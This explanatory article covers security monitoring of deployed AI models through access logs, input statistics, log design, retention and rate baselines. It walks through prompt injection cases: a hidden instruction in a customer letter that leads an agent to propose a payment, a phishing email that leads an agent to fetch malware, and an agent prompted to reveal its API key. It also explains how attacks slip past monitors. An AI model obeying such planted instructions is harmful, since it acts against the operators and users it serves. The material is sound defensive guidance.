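# Security monitoring of deployed AI models with access logs and input statistics

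## What access records and input statistics each reveal about an attack

Security monitoring of a deployed AI model means watching the model in use to notice attacks and misuse early enough to act. Organisations monitor predictive models, such as a classifier that detects fraudulent payments, as well as language models and agents, which are language models that can also act through software tools. They use two kinds of evidence. An access log records who called the model, with which credential, from where, when and how often. Input statistics describe the content of the calls, particularly whether a text, image or row of data resembles what the model normally receives. Several common attacks leave a clear trace in one and none in the other.

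### One request from login to answer

For example, an insurance company employee might use a language model to summarize a customer's letter. When she logs in to the company's claims application, the login service checks her password and records her name, the time, her device, her network address and whether the login succeeded. She then opens the letter and clicks a button, and the application sends a request to the inference endpoint, the address at which a deployed model receives inputs and returns outputs. The request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account. A gateway in front of the model checks the key, counts the request against a limit and records the key, the time, the source address and the size of the input in tokens, the word fragments used to measure text for language models. Both records are access evidence, which does not depend on what the letter says.

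The content evidence comes from the input itself, which the application assembles from its developers' fixed instructions, the employee's request and the text of the letter. Software can test that input before the model processes it, or store it and test it afterwards. After the model produces the summary, the system can log the output, the model version and any errors. A request record combines all these items in one entry. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, describes monitoring that combines them in this way, recording the date, time and user alongside inputs, outputs and system behaviour.

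If the insurer rents its model, the evidence is also split between the provider, which supplies the model, and the deployer, here the insurer. The provider may see one API key for the whole company, while the insurer can see each employee's activity. If a thief logs in with an employee's password, the insurer's log therefore shows that employee's name, while the provider sees the company's usual key. If a thief instead copies the API key and calls the endpoint from elsewhere, the calls bypass the claims application and appear only in the endpoint's records.

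### Five attacks and their traces

Evasion means crafting an input that makes the model give a wrong answer the attacker wants. For example, a spammer might word an email so that a spam filter lets it through. The attacker usually has to search for an input that works. According to OWASP, this search takes thousands of queries to the model if the attacker knows nothing about its internals, and none if the attacker can prepare the input on a similar model.

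Model extraction copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers. Practitioners call it distillation when someone uses the answers to train another model, as in the campaigns of 2026. An attacker can spread the queries over coordinated accounts, which look separate even though one party runs them for one purpose.

Prompt injection places instructions in a language model's input to make it act against its operator's or user's wishes. The attacker can type the instructions in or hide them in material the model will read later. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber security agencies from five countries, gives the example of a phishing email whose instructions lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

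An attacker with a stolen password or API key does not need to trick the model. The attacker uses the model as the owner would, often to get free computing.

Resource exhaustion overloads a system or drains its budget. One form is the sponge attack, an input designed to consume excessive computing power, memory or calls. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports that joint guidance by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four allied agencies describes two other forms. Denial-of-tokens uses up a quota so that legitimate users are locked out, and denial-of-wallet runs up the bill.

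| Attack | What the access log shows | What the inputs show | Where the attack can stay invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Many requests during the search; a single request if the attacker prepared the input elsewhere | Runs of nearly identical inputs during the search; a finished input that resembles normal ones by design | In the access log if the attacker prepared the input elsewhere, and often in the inputs too |
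| Model extraction | High volume from one account, or modest volume from each of many | Ordinary inputs one by one; a systematic pattern across the whole set | In tests of single inputs; in the access log if many accounts share the work |
| Prompt injection through a document | A normal user at a normal time and rate | Instructions in a place where the application expects data | In the access log |
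| Stolen key used for ordinary questions | An unfamiliar source address, odd hours, or a rise in volume or cost | Nothing unusual | In the inputs |
| Resource exhaustion | Jumps in requests, tokens, errors or cost | Complex or looping queries in some cases, ordinary text in others | In the inputs if the flood consists of ordinary requests |

Detecting evasion and extraction requires both kinds of evidence. An operator can spot a run of near-copies only by comparing each input with earlier ones, a method called stateful detection. The operator also has to know which inputs belong together, and the account name or session number that groups them comes from the access records. OWASP likewise says that the value of such tests depends on reliably grouping inputs by actor, source or context. It also warns that legitimate users who test a model systematically can look just like attackers.

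### A hostile letter and a legitimate user

OWASP writes in its advice on agents that "Authentication confirms identity, not intent". Suppose the customer's letter contains an instruction for the model to recommend immediate payment, in white type that is invisible on the employee's screen. Every entry in the access log is correct and normal, because the employee is who she claims to be, logged in at her usual hour, and opened one letter.

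To notice the letter, the insurer needs a baseline, a stored sample or summary of past traffic to compare it with. Suppose it keeps 1,000 letters from the previous month. Software turns each letter into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this invented example uses two to keep the arithmetic simple. The baseline centres on (0.70, 0.20), and 99 percent of its letters lie within 0.25 of that point.

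A new, harmless letter at (0.75, 0.25) is 0.07 from the centre. The hostile letter at (0.40, 0.60) is √(0.30² + 0.40²) = 0.50 from the centre. This distance serves as the anomaly score, which measures how far an input, an account or a batch of traffic is from the baseline. With the alarm threshold set at 0.25, only the hostile letter raises an alarm.

One success proves little, so the insurer tests the system on 20 letters that contain planted instructions and 1,000 fresh letters that do not. The system flags 14 of the 20, a detection rate of 70 percent, and 10 of the 1,000 harmless letters, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A lower threshold would catch some of the six missed letters but also stop more harmless ones. Some attacks may go undetected at any threshold with a tolerable false-alarm rate, because one hostile sentence in a long, ordinary letter hardly changes the letter's embedding.

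Then a hailstorm hits the region, and customers write about dented cars and broken roof tiles. The average harmless letter moves to (0.55, 0.40), which is 0.25 from the old centre, and a large share of letters now raise alarms although nobody is attacking. This change over time in the distribution of inputs is called drift, whatever its cause.

A test for unusual inputs can flag harmless inputs, as with the hailstorm letters, or miss attacks, as with the six missed letters. OWASP lists both as limits of the method. It considers such tests often ineffective against evasion because the attacker deliberately makes the input resemble normal ones. Adversarial patches are a partial exception, since these visible changes to one area of an image, such as a sticker on a traffic sign, can still stand out.

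Access logs can be misleading when an attacker acts through an AI agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad rights over contracts and payments. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's rights and approves payments. Because the actions run under a trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a report on a workshop that NIST, the US standards institute, held on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants. The report warns that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may not capture prompt injection, changes in model behaviour or unauthorised agent actions.

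### A stolen key and ordinary questions

In the reverse case, a thief uses the insurer's API key to summarise letters much like the insurer's own. No improvement in embeddings will help, because there is a mathematical limit on how well misuse can be detected. In *Statistical foundations of audit trail analysis for the detection of computer misuse*, Helman and Liepins (1993) treated computer transactions as the output of two random processes, normal use N and misuse M. They proved that the maximum accuracy of any misuse detector depends on how far the probability densities of the two processes differ.

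A simple version of such a ceiling is easy to write down. Let an alarm rule flag some set A of possible requests. Its detection rate is M(A), the probability that a misuse request falls in A, and its false-alarm rate is N(A). Whatever set the operator chooses,

M(A) − N(A) ≤ ½ Σ |M(x) − N(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible requests x. If the thief's questions have the same distribution as the staff's, the right-hand side is zero. Any test of the inputs then flags the thief exactly as often as it flags the staff.

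The ceiling can rise when x includes access data. Suppose that 2 percent of the insurer's requests and 90 percent of the thief's come from an unfamiliar network. An alarm on unfamiliar networks then has a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, even though the questions are as ordinary as before. Adding a field to the record never lowers the ceiling, but it may not raise it either, for example if the thief works from inside the insurer's network.

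Access records are also poor evidence of an attack when normal use is erratic. METR (2026), which evaluates advanced AI models, describes such a case. In March 2026, one of its researchers ran agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. A flaw in the application silently disabled the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, prompted an agent to reveal its API key, and used about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models over three weeks.

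METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed. Its evaluations regularly use large volumes of tokens, and staff were used to floods of error messages about rate limits, many of them spurious. The internal usage dashboard did not show rate-limited requests to all users. The model developer had granted the credits for free, so spending had no natural ceiling, and there was no way at the time to set a limit on such a key. METR discovered the theft when it recognised that the rise in usage did not come from an evaluation. It has since added spending alerts where possible, set up monitoring for unusual use of keys and worked to remove uninformative alerts. The only plainly odd input in METR's account is the prompt that asked for the key, which came before the three weeks of illicit use.

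Unlike METR, a small team in Mexico had a low spending baseline. *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* (Maruccia) reports a developer's account that the team's key was compromised in February and its bill, normally $180 a month, reached $82,000 in two days. That is about $41,000 a day, nearly 7,000 times the normal $6, so any comparison with past spending would have raised an alarm within hours. METR lost a similar amount, about $29,000 a day on average, but the spending was mistaken for research.

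### From audit records to tests of the input

Monitoring access logs is a much older practice than deploying the AI models it now protects. According to the textbook chapter *A Historical Perspective*, James P. Anderson wrote in a 1980 technical report for a classified customer that audit records, the logs a computer keeps of its users' actions, could reveal misuse. In 1985, the US Navy funded the research institute SRI to build a prototype called the Intrusion Detection Expert System, the first system to combine statistical and rule-based techniques in one application.

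Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (presented in 1986, published in a journal in 1987) set out the general method. A system built on this model keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour, compares every new audit record with the matching profile, reports anomalies and updates the profile. Separate rules detect known forms of misuse. Today the profile would be called a baseline, and the measure of deviation from it an anomaly score.

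Audit records of this kind were of little use against evasion. An adversarial image is a valid file from a valid user, so a conventional input check, such as one that blocks database commands in a web form, does not reject it. Researchers therefore began to test the input itself. Early examples are *Early methods for detecting adversarial images* by Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) and *On detecting adversarial perturbations* by Metzen and colleagues (2017).

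OWASP describes several families of tests for detecting manipulated inputs. Some measure statistical properties in which manipulated inputs tend to differ from natural ones. Others train a second network to recognise attacks, often from the main model's internal features. Feature squeezing runs the model on the original input and a simplified copy, then compares the two answers, because a finely tuned manipulation is expected to fail when detail is lost. Attackers can craft inputs that fool both the detector and the model. Florian Tramèr's 2022 paper on the difficulty of detection is titled *Detecting adversarial examples is (nearly) as hard as classifying them*.

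OWASP's guide now covers access logs and input statistics under one heading, "monitoring of use", but it still classes access controls as information security and input tests as AI engineering.

### What official guidance asks operators to watch

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* covers both access records and input statistics. The US National Security Agency published it in April 2024 with CISA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that run externally developed AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially where both the threat and the value at stake are high. It does not apply to organisations that only use an AI system someone else has deployed.

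The agencies ask operators to log inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, to automate alerts, and to watch for:

- fraudulent login attempts;
- attempts to access or elicit data from the model, or to aggregate its responses;
- high-frequency or repetitive inputs, which may indicate automated attempts at compromise;
- data drift, which may indicate a compromised model;
- unauthorised changes to the model's architecture or configuration.

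They also want alerts for "oracle-style" attempts, in which an attacker learns from the model's answers to repeated queries, and a way to block suspected users immediately. The list relates to most of the five attacks. The document mentions prompt injection elsewhere, as something input validation should keep out rather than something to monitor. It sets no thresholds, names no statistical test for drift and does not explain how to link a suspicious login to a suspicious input. It does urge data science, infrastructure and cybersecurity teams to raise their concerns with one another.

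The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with many of the same partners, builds on the 2024 document and adds a recommendation to compare incoming data statistically with training data. It also gives a rule of thumb that gradual change suggests drift, while abrupt and dramatic change suggests an attack. The rule is weak because one of the document's own examples of a cause of drift is an upstream switch from miles to kilometres, which would change the inputs abruptly.

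The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends the most extensive monitoring. The agencies consider monitoring inputs and outputs insufficient for agents. They want operators to monitor tool calls, memory interactions, internal reasoning, decisions and actions, and to log every change of identity or privilege. They also recommend several independent monitoring systems that check an agent's own reports against the system logs. They concede that the logs grow very large and repetitive, which makes meaningful signals harder to extract. They still list the 2024 document as a resource.

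The guidance on token consumption, also from 2026, advises organisations to send token counts to the platform where their security staff collect and compare alerts, because an unusual spike can be a sign of data theft as well as resource exhaustion.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published a further document, whose ten practices deal with agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary directed it. An assistant that obeys the hidden paragraph in a customer's letter therefore falls outside the new category, and the operator has to look for it with the monitoring that the earlier documents describe.

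## Choosing what to log and how long to keep it

Under the official guidance, operators should log inputs, outputs and errors, but they choose the fields of each entry. That choice limits every later test, because nobody can compare or investigate data that the operator never recorded. Recording everything is also risky, because prompts can contain medical details, passwords and trade secrets, and a large store of them attracts thieves.

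### The fields of a request record

The table shows a complete, invented request record. In this example, the insurer has turned its letter summariser into an agent with two tools, one that looks up a policy and one that proposes a payment. An employee has just opened the letter with the hidden instruction to recommend immediate payment.

| Field | Entry in the record | What the insurer could miss without it |
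|---|---|---|
| Request ID | r-7f31c2 | Attacks that show only when access data and input data are side by side |
| Time | 12 November 2026, 09:14:07.382 UTC | Bursts of requests; use at odd hours |
| User | Employee 2207, claims handler | A thief with one employee's password, since all staff share the company's key |
| Credential | Key "claims-03" (a label, not the secret itself) | A forgotten key that suddenly becomes active |
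| Session | s-5521, request 14 | An attack spread over several harmless-looking messages |
| Network source | 10.20.4.17, office network | A stolen key that a thief uses for ordinary questions |
| Model and prompt version | Model build 2026-10-30; fixed instructions v18 | An unauthorised change to the model or its instructions |
| Input | "Summarise this letter", with the full text of document d-88213, uploaded by a customer | Hidden instructions; near-copies; systematic querying |
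| Output | A summary that ends "Recommend immediate payment" | A leak of confidential data; proof that an injection worked |
| Token counts | 1,460 in, 212 out | A bill that an attacker runs up with a few very long requests |
| Filter decisions | Injection filter: score 0.31, threshold 0.80, allowed | An attacker who rewords a blocked prompt until one version passes |
| Tool calls | Policy lookup, allowed; payment proposal of €4,800, allowed without human approval | Harmful actions by an agent whose written answer looks normal |

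The access fields in this record are all normal, and the injection filter let the letter through. The order of events is suspicious because the agent read a document from outside the company and then proposed a payment. OWASP recommends watching for sensitive operations after an agent retrieves external material. An analyst can do this only if the record shows where the input came from and which tools the agent used afterwards.

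For each tool call, OWASP suggests logging the tool's name, its arguments or a hash of them, the identity that invoked it, the target, and whether a human approved it. It also suggests logging what an agent writes to its memory, because an instruction planted there can affect a later session. Operators can also log the agent's stated reasoning to check whether its actions depart from its plan. OWASP warns that this reasoning is model output and may not reflect the computation that produced the action.

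The model version needs care when the insurer rents its model, because the provider may replace the model without changing the product name. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a catalogue of testable security requirements, includes the exact identifier of a hosted model in its logging requirements. *feat(C12): consolidate logging requirements from all chapters into C12*, by Komenda (2026), one of the project's leaders, gathered 12 scattered logging requirements into a single chapter. These requirements also cover the confidence scores of input filters, the documents a system retrieves to answer a question, and any use of an agent's kill switch.

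Events other than successful requests are also worth logging. OWASP advises recording new model versions, rollbacks, edits to prompts and changes to the detection system. Refused and failed calls matter too, because the theft of METR's API key was harder to notice when some of these calls were not displayed.

Commercial products supply part of the record. According to Cloudflare's *Logging*, the company's AI gateway can log the prompt, response, provider, time, status, tokens, cost, duration and calling software. That list omits the employee, the session and the version of the fixed instructions, so the insurer's own application would have to add them.

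### Identifiers that join the two kinds of data

The information about each request is split across systems. The claims application records the employee and the document, while the gateway records the key and the network address. To link these records, the application creates a request ID when the employee clicks the button and sends it with the request. Every system that handles the request writes that ID into its own log.

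The log can also include a session label, which connects the messages of one conversation, and a document ID, which connects a letter to every request that included it. The insurer can store the ID that the provider returns with each answer, so that both companies can find the same call in an investigation. This link breaks if an intermediary strips user metadata. The session field should contain a label and never the live session token, because anyone who found it in the log could take over the session.

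Without a shared ID, analysts have to match entries by time. Suppose the insurer's staff send 100,000 requests in an eight-hour day, about 3.5 per second, and the two systems' clocks differ by up to five seconds. Each access entry could then match any of about 35 content entries. Token counts might narrow the choice, but they help least with a run of near-copies, because these have similar lengths. OWASP's *Implement Security Logging and Monitoring* recommends synchronising clocks across systems. If the clocks agree to within a tenth of a second, each access entry has on average less than one wrong candidate, though bursts of requests would still make some matches ambiguous.

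A data scientist might find 14 suspicious letters but be unable to tell whether they came through one account or 14, and a security analyst might find a stolen key with no way to see what the thief asked.

Logs from different suppliers are even harder to join. *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed internet standard, argues that no standard exists for logging what agents do. The problems it lists include formats that vary between vendors and logs that do not link an agent's identity to its actions. It proposes a common format with a fixed list of action types.

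### Full text, redacted text, embeddings or hashes

The input and output are the most useful fields for many investigations and also the most sensitive. An operator can store them in four forms.

| Stored form | What an analyst can do | What a statistical test can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Read the attack and see what it aimed at | Run any test, including one invented later | Anyone who gets into the log can read everything |
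| Redacted text | Read most attacks without names or account numbers | Run most text tests, if the operator redacts the baseline in the same way | Redaction misses some personal data and can remove evidence |
| Embeddings only | See which inputs resemble one another, but not read them | Measure distance from the baseline, find near-copies, detect drift | Analysts cannot confirm an alarm by reading the input |
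| Hashes only | Check whether a known text has appeared | Count exact repeats | A change of one character hides the match |

A hash is a short, fixed-length code computed from a text. SHA-256, a common method, turns "hello" into a code that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into an unrelated-looking one that begins 185f8db3. Comparing hashes can therefore reveal an attacker who sends an identical prompt from 200 accounts, but not one who puts a different customer's name into each copy.

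Hashes also protect short, predictable texts poorly. Someone who steals the log can hash every possible policy number and look for matches. A keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the computation, prevents this as long as the thief does not also get the key.

If the insurer kept only embeddings, it could still measure how far the hostile letter is from its baseline, but the analyst who receives the alarm could not tell from the numbers whether the letter contains an attack or merely describes an unusual accident. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so an operator that changes its embedding model without keeping the text has to build a new baseline. Embeddings are also not anonymous, because software trained for the purpose can reconstruct much of a short text from them.

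Redaction can remove information an investigator needs. If several hostile letters ask for payment to the same bank account, masking the account number hides the connection between them. Replacing it with the same placeholder each time, such as "ACCOUNT-17", preserves the connection without showing the number.

Privacy is a better reason than storage space to discard the text and keep embeddings, because the space saved is a weak reason on its own. At 100,000 requests a day, the insurer collects about 18 million records in six months. At 6 kilobytes of text each, these records fill about 110 gigabytes. Embeddings of 1,000 numbers at 4 bytes each would still need about 73 gigabytes, while 32-byte hashes would need less than 1 gigabyte.

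OWASP's guide to input threats lists the content of inputs and outputs among the things logs may include, subject to legal and privacy constraints. A draft of OWASP's AISVS logging chapter, published in a partly translated Japanese edition as *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, is stricter. By default, operators would log only metadata, such as the user, session, model version, token count, filter outcome and a hash of the input. They would log full text only after a security-relevant event, such as a filter alarm, or where explicit user consent and a documented legal basis require it. The draft assigns the metadata rule to level 1, which OWASP intends for every AI system, and the restriction on full text to level 2, for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions.

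Some software already separates text from metadata. In *LLM logging*, GitLab tells developers of its coding platform to use a logging function that follows a setting for expanded AI logging, and not to log sensitive user data without authorisation.

Storing text only after an alarm protects privacy, but it loses the text of attacks that the alarm misses. The hostile letter in the invented record scored 0.31 against a threshold of 0.80, so the insurer would not have logged its text. The insurer could perhaps recover the letter from its claims archive, but a prompt that an attacker typed might exist nowhere else. The rule also leaves the insurer without ordinary texts for measuring false alarms.

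One compromise is to keep encrypted full text for a limited period, then reduce it to embeddings and keyed hashes. The operator can keep a small random sample of redacted text for longer to test new detection methods. When an alarm occurs, the operator can copy the related records to separate storage before they are due for deletion. OWASP recommends such forensic holds so that routine log rotation does not destroy evidence.

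### How long to keep the records

The retention period has to be longer than the time attackers typically go unnoticed. If METR had kept prompts for only 14 days, then by the time it discovered the three-week theft, it would have lost the prompt in which someone asked for its key. Baselines may need a longer history. An insurer that keeps a year of weekly averages can check whether a change in its letters also occurred in last year's hail season, without keeping the old letters.

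Privacy law and contracts can limit what a provider keeps and for how long. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids organisations from keeping personal data longer than their purpose requires. Some business customers also negotiate zero data retention, an agreement that the provider will not store their prompts and outputs after answering. The provider then has to test inputs as they arrive and rely on access data afterwards. The contract's wording determines whether it may keep embeddings or hashes. If it may not, only the customer can compare today's inputs with last month's.

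The logs need protection because an attacker who copies them gets every user's prompts. The AISVS draft calls for access control, encryption in storage and in transit, and automatic masking of personal data and credentials before logging. Operators can also record every search of the logs to help enforce their rules on who may read prompts.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets minimum logging duties for the systems it classes as high-risk. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, creditworthiness, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance among the high-risk areas. A model that prices health policies falls within these areas, but an assistant that summarises letters about car damage probably doesn't.

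Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the system's operation. The article does not prescribe particular fields for most systems, but logs for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

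Article 19 requires providers to keep automatically generated logs that are under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says deployers must choose a period that suits the system's purpose, and that other EU or national law can change the minimum. It adds that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

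In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500 points out that these dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

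Article 12 sets no retention period, so it does not justify storing prompts for years, although OWASP cites it as an example of a rule that calls for keeping records for several years.

A log that records every technical event may still not satisfy the Act. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, argues that logging inputs, outputs, times, tool calls and model versions is not enough where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The invented record has this weakness because it shows that no human approved the payment proposal, but not whose job it was to check it.

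### Making a log tamper-evident

An intruder who can edit the log can remove the evidence of the attack. GovTech's *Logging and Monitoring*, guidance from Singapore's government technology agency, therefore recommends storing logs apart from the system that produces them and granting only read access as far as possible. Tamper-evident logging adds a way to discover changes that someone makes anyway. OWASP describes signed receipts with an independent time stamp, and *Agent Audit Trail* proposes linking the entries in a chain. A system that combines both works as follows:

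1. After each answer, the logging service computes separate hashes of the input xᵢ, the output yᵢ and the context cᵢ, which includes the model version and settings.
2. It combines them with the hash of the previous record: hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, H(xᵢ), H(cᵢ), H(yᵢ)), where H is the hash function.
3. It signs hᵢ with a secret key.
4. An independent time-stamping service signs hᵢ together with the current time.
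5. An auditor later recomputes the hashes and checks both signatures.

If someone alters record 500, its hash no longer matches the value that went into record 501. An intruder without the signing key cannot repair the chain. An insider with the key can recompute and sign every record from 500 onwards, but cannot obtain backdated time stamps. Deleting the newest records is harder to notice, because the shorter chain is still valid. The operator can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party.

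The chain contains only hashes of the texts, so the insurer can delete a letter at the end of its retention period without breaking the chain. The logging service can add a random value to each text before hashing it, and delete that value along with the text, so that nobody can guess a short text from its hash.

An auditor can usually check a conventional program's log by running the program again on the same input and comparing the results. This check is less reliable for a language model, which usually chooses each token partly at random. A second run on the hostile letter might produce a harmless summary, but the difference would not prove that someone falsified the log.

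For this reason, OWASP says that a signature on the output alone proves little and that the receipt must also bind the input and context. Even then, an exact rerun may be impossible, because the provider may have withdrawn that model version and small numerical differences between computers can change the text. OWASP also says that an agent's receipt should show under whose authority it acted and which tools it had available. If signatures must stay verifiable for many years, the operator also needs to plan for signature methods that quantum computers cannot break.

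### A log with missing entries

A valid chain of signatures does not prove that the system logged every event. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's files, had such a logging gap in 2025. The main account is *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, by a researcher at Pistachio, a security training company. Normally, when a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the audit log recorded that Copilot had accessed the file on the user's behalf. If the user asked Copilot not to link to the file, it still gave the summary, but the log recorded no access.

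The researcher found the problem on 4 July while trying to trigger log entries for a product test, and reported it to Microsoft. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same flaw about a year earlier. Microsoft rated it "important" and scheduled the full fix for 17 August. According to Pistachio, Microsoft said it would not notify customers or issue a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track vulnerabilities.

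As a result, any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August 2025 may have an incomplete audit log. A departing employee could have read confidential files through Copilot without leaving the usual trace. Hospitals and other regulated organisations may have relied on the log to show who had seen personal data. The gap could also arise by accident, so a missing entry does not indicate an attack. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) classifies the case as an AI incident, although it describes no specific harm. Such harm would be hard to find because the records that would reveal it are missing.

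In the Copilot case, the wording of a user's request determined whether an access appeared in the log. In a safer design, the file store records each access itself, regardless of what the assistant later writes. Callers can also affect logging through request headers. Cloudflare's gateway accepts one that keeps a request's text out of the log and another that controls the entire log entry. The first is useful for privacy, but someone with a stolen key could try either, so an operator that relies on these logs for security should not let callers set these headers.

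Microsoft had a second logging gap in the same year. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, failed to log certain administrative actions involving the sharing, authentication, logging and publication of agents from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. Someone could therefore have changed an agent's security settings without leaving a record. Microsoft fixed the problem by 5 October, but logging for two of the four event types later became unreliable again and was still unreliable in March 2026.

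Operators can look for gaps in the logs by sending known test requests every day, including some worded in unusual ways, and checking that each system recorded them. They can also compare the gateway's count of calls with the number of stored request records.

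## Finding misuse in accounts, keys and request rates

An operator with complete access records can often detect a stolen password or API key without reading any prompts, because the thief's location, hours of use or number of requests may differ from the owner's.

### Signs of a stolen password or key

| Sign | What the operator compares | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Failed logins | Failures in the last few minutes with the usual number at that time | A service account with an outdated password |
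| New location or device | Country, network and device with those the account used before | A business trip or a new laptop |
| One credential in two places | The distance between two uses with the time between them | A private network that routes traffic through another country |
| Sudden volume | Requests this hour with the account's baseline | A backlog after a storm |
| Unusual hours | Activity now with past activity at the same hour of the week | A deadline or a scheduled job |
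| Sharp rise in cost | Tokens multiplied by their price, with past spending | A switch to a more expensive model |

Fifty failed logins on one account suggest that someone is guessing its password, while one failure on each of 50 accounts suggests password spraying, in which an attacker tries a common password on many accounts. Counting failures per account misses spraying, so the operator also needs counts per source address and for the whole company. OWASP advises logging both failed and successful attempts, and temporarily blocking users after repeated failures. Failure counts can miss a stolen API key, because a thief with a working key may cause no failures.

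The operator can check whether a credential is being used in two places by calculating how fast its owner would have had to travel between logins. Suppose an employee logs in from Frankfurt at 09:14 and from São Paulo at 09:40. The cities are about 9,800 kilometres apart, so she would have had to travel at more than 22,000 kilometres an hour. This test does not suit keys used by software, because a company may run the same application in both cities. For those keys, the operator can list the servers that should use each one and raise an alarm when a request comes from any other address.

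Several weak signs of misuse in a row can be strong evidence. Microsoft (2026) describes intrusions into cloud accounts since May 2026 that began with unusual sign-ins. The attackers then added their own login methods, made large numbers of automated calls and downloaded files. An operator that connects the unusual sign-in with the new login method may be able to act before the downloads.

### A baseline for each account and hour of the week

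Whether 30 requests in an hour is a lot depends on the account and the hour. A week has 168 hours, so an operator can calculate 168 averages for each account, each with a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the counts vary around the average. The anomaly score for a new hour is

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where x is the number of requests in that hour, and μ and σ are the account's average and standard deviation for the same hour of the week. If an insurance employee usually sends 40 requests between 10 and 11 on Tuesday mornings and none on Sunday nights, 30 requests are ordinary on Tuesday and suspicious on Sunday. The formula fails for the Sunday hour, because a history of zeros has a standard deviation of zero. There the operator can simply raise an alarm for any activity.

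*Deep dive*, a guide from the log analysis software maker Splunk, explains how to build a similar baseline for failed logins. The software counts failures on each machine in five-minute intervals and groups the counts by hour of the day and, if needed, day of the week. It then identifies which counts are rare in each group. Splunk recommends at least 30 days of data and weekly retraining. By default, the software flags the least likely 1 percent of counts. A day has 288 five-minute intervals, so this setting produces about three alarms per machine per day even when nothing is wrong.

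Thirty days contain each hour of the week only four or five times, so one public holiday can distort the average. The operator can collect a longer history or merge similar hours, such as 10 to 11 on Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays. For a new employee with no history, the operator can start with the baseline of colleagues in the same job.

Regular retraining also helps a patient thief. If he increases his use by a few percent each week, the baseline rises too. The operator can see this growth by also comparing current traffic with a baseline from several months earlier.

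### Bursts in normal use

Suppose an account averages 40 requests an hour and one day sends 70 in an hour. A common starting point is the Poisson model, which describes events that occur independently at a steady average rate. In this model the variance equals the average, so the standard deviation is √40 = 6.3. The score, which is the number of standard deviations above the average, is (70 − 40) / 6.3 = 4.7. The model predicts 70 or more requests in about one hour out of 90,000, or once in ten years of continuous use. An operator that trusted this prediction would probably suspend the account.

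If the operator instead measures the variation in the account's own history, it might find a standard deviation of 20. The score is then 30 / 20 = 1.5, and the hour is unremarkable.

The Poisson model fails here because requests to an AI model are rarely independent. Suppose the employee handles an average of four claims an hour and the application sends ten requests for each claim, so the average is still 40 requests. If the claims follow the Poisson model, their standard deviation is √4 = 2 claims, or 20 requests. She generates 70 requests by handling seven claims, and she handles seven or more in about 11 percent of hours. Automatic retries and scheduled jobs also make usage burstier than simple models predict.

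An alarm set at three standard deviations has a threshold of 59 requests under the Poisson model and 100 under the measured variation. The higher threshold avoids many false alarms, but a thief can add 30 requests to an average hour without triggering it. A longer window can make the theft easier to detect. Over an eight-hour day the thief adds 240 requests, while the standard deviation of the daily total is 20 × √8 = 57 if the hours are independent, which gives a score of 4.2. Busy hours often follow one another, though, so the operator should measure the variation of daily totals directly.

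A measured standard deviation can also be misleading if the history contains an old attack. Suppose an account sent 40 requests in each of 99 hours and 5,000 in one. Its average is about 90 and its standard deviation nearly 500, so a new burst of 1,000 requests is only 1.8 standard deviations above the average. The operator can remove confirmed incidents from the history, or use the median and other measures that a single extreme hour barely changes.

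### Rate limits as a delay and an alarm

A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can send in a given time. The delay it imposes on an attack is

time = queries needed / (limit per account × number of accounts).

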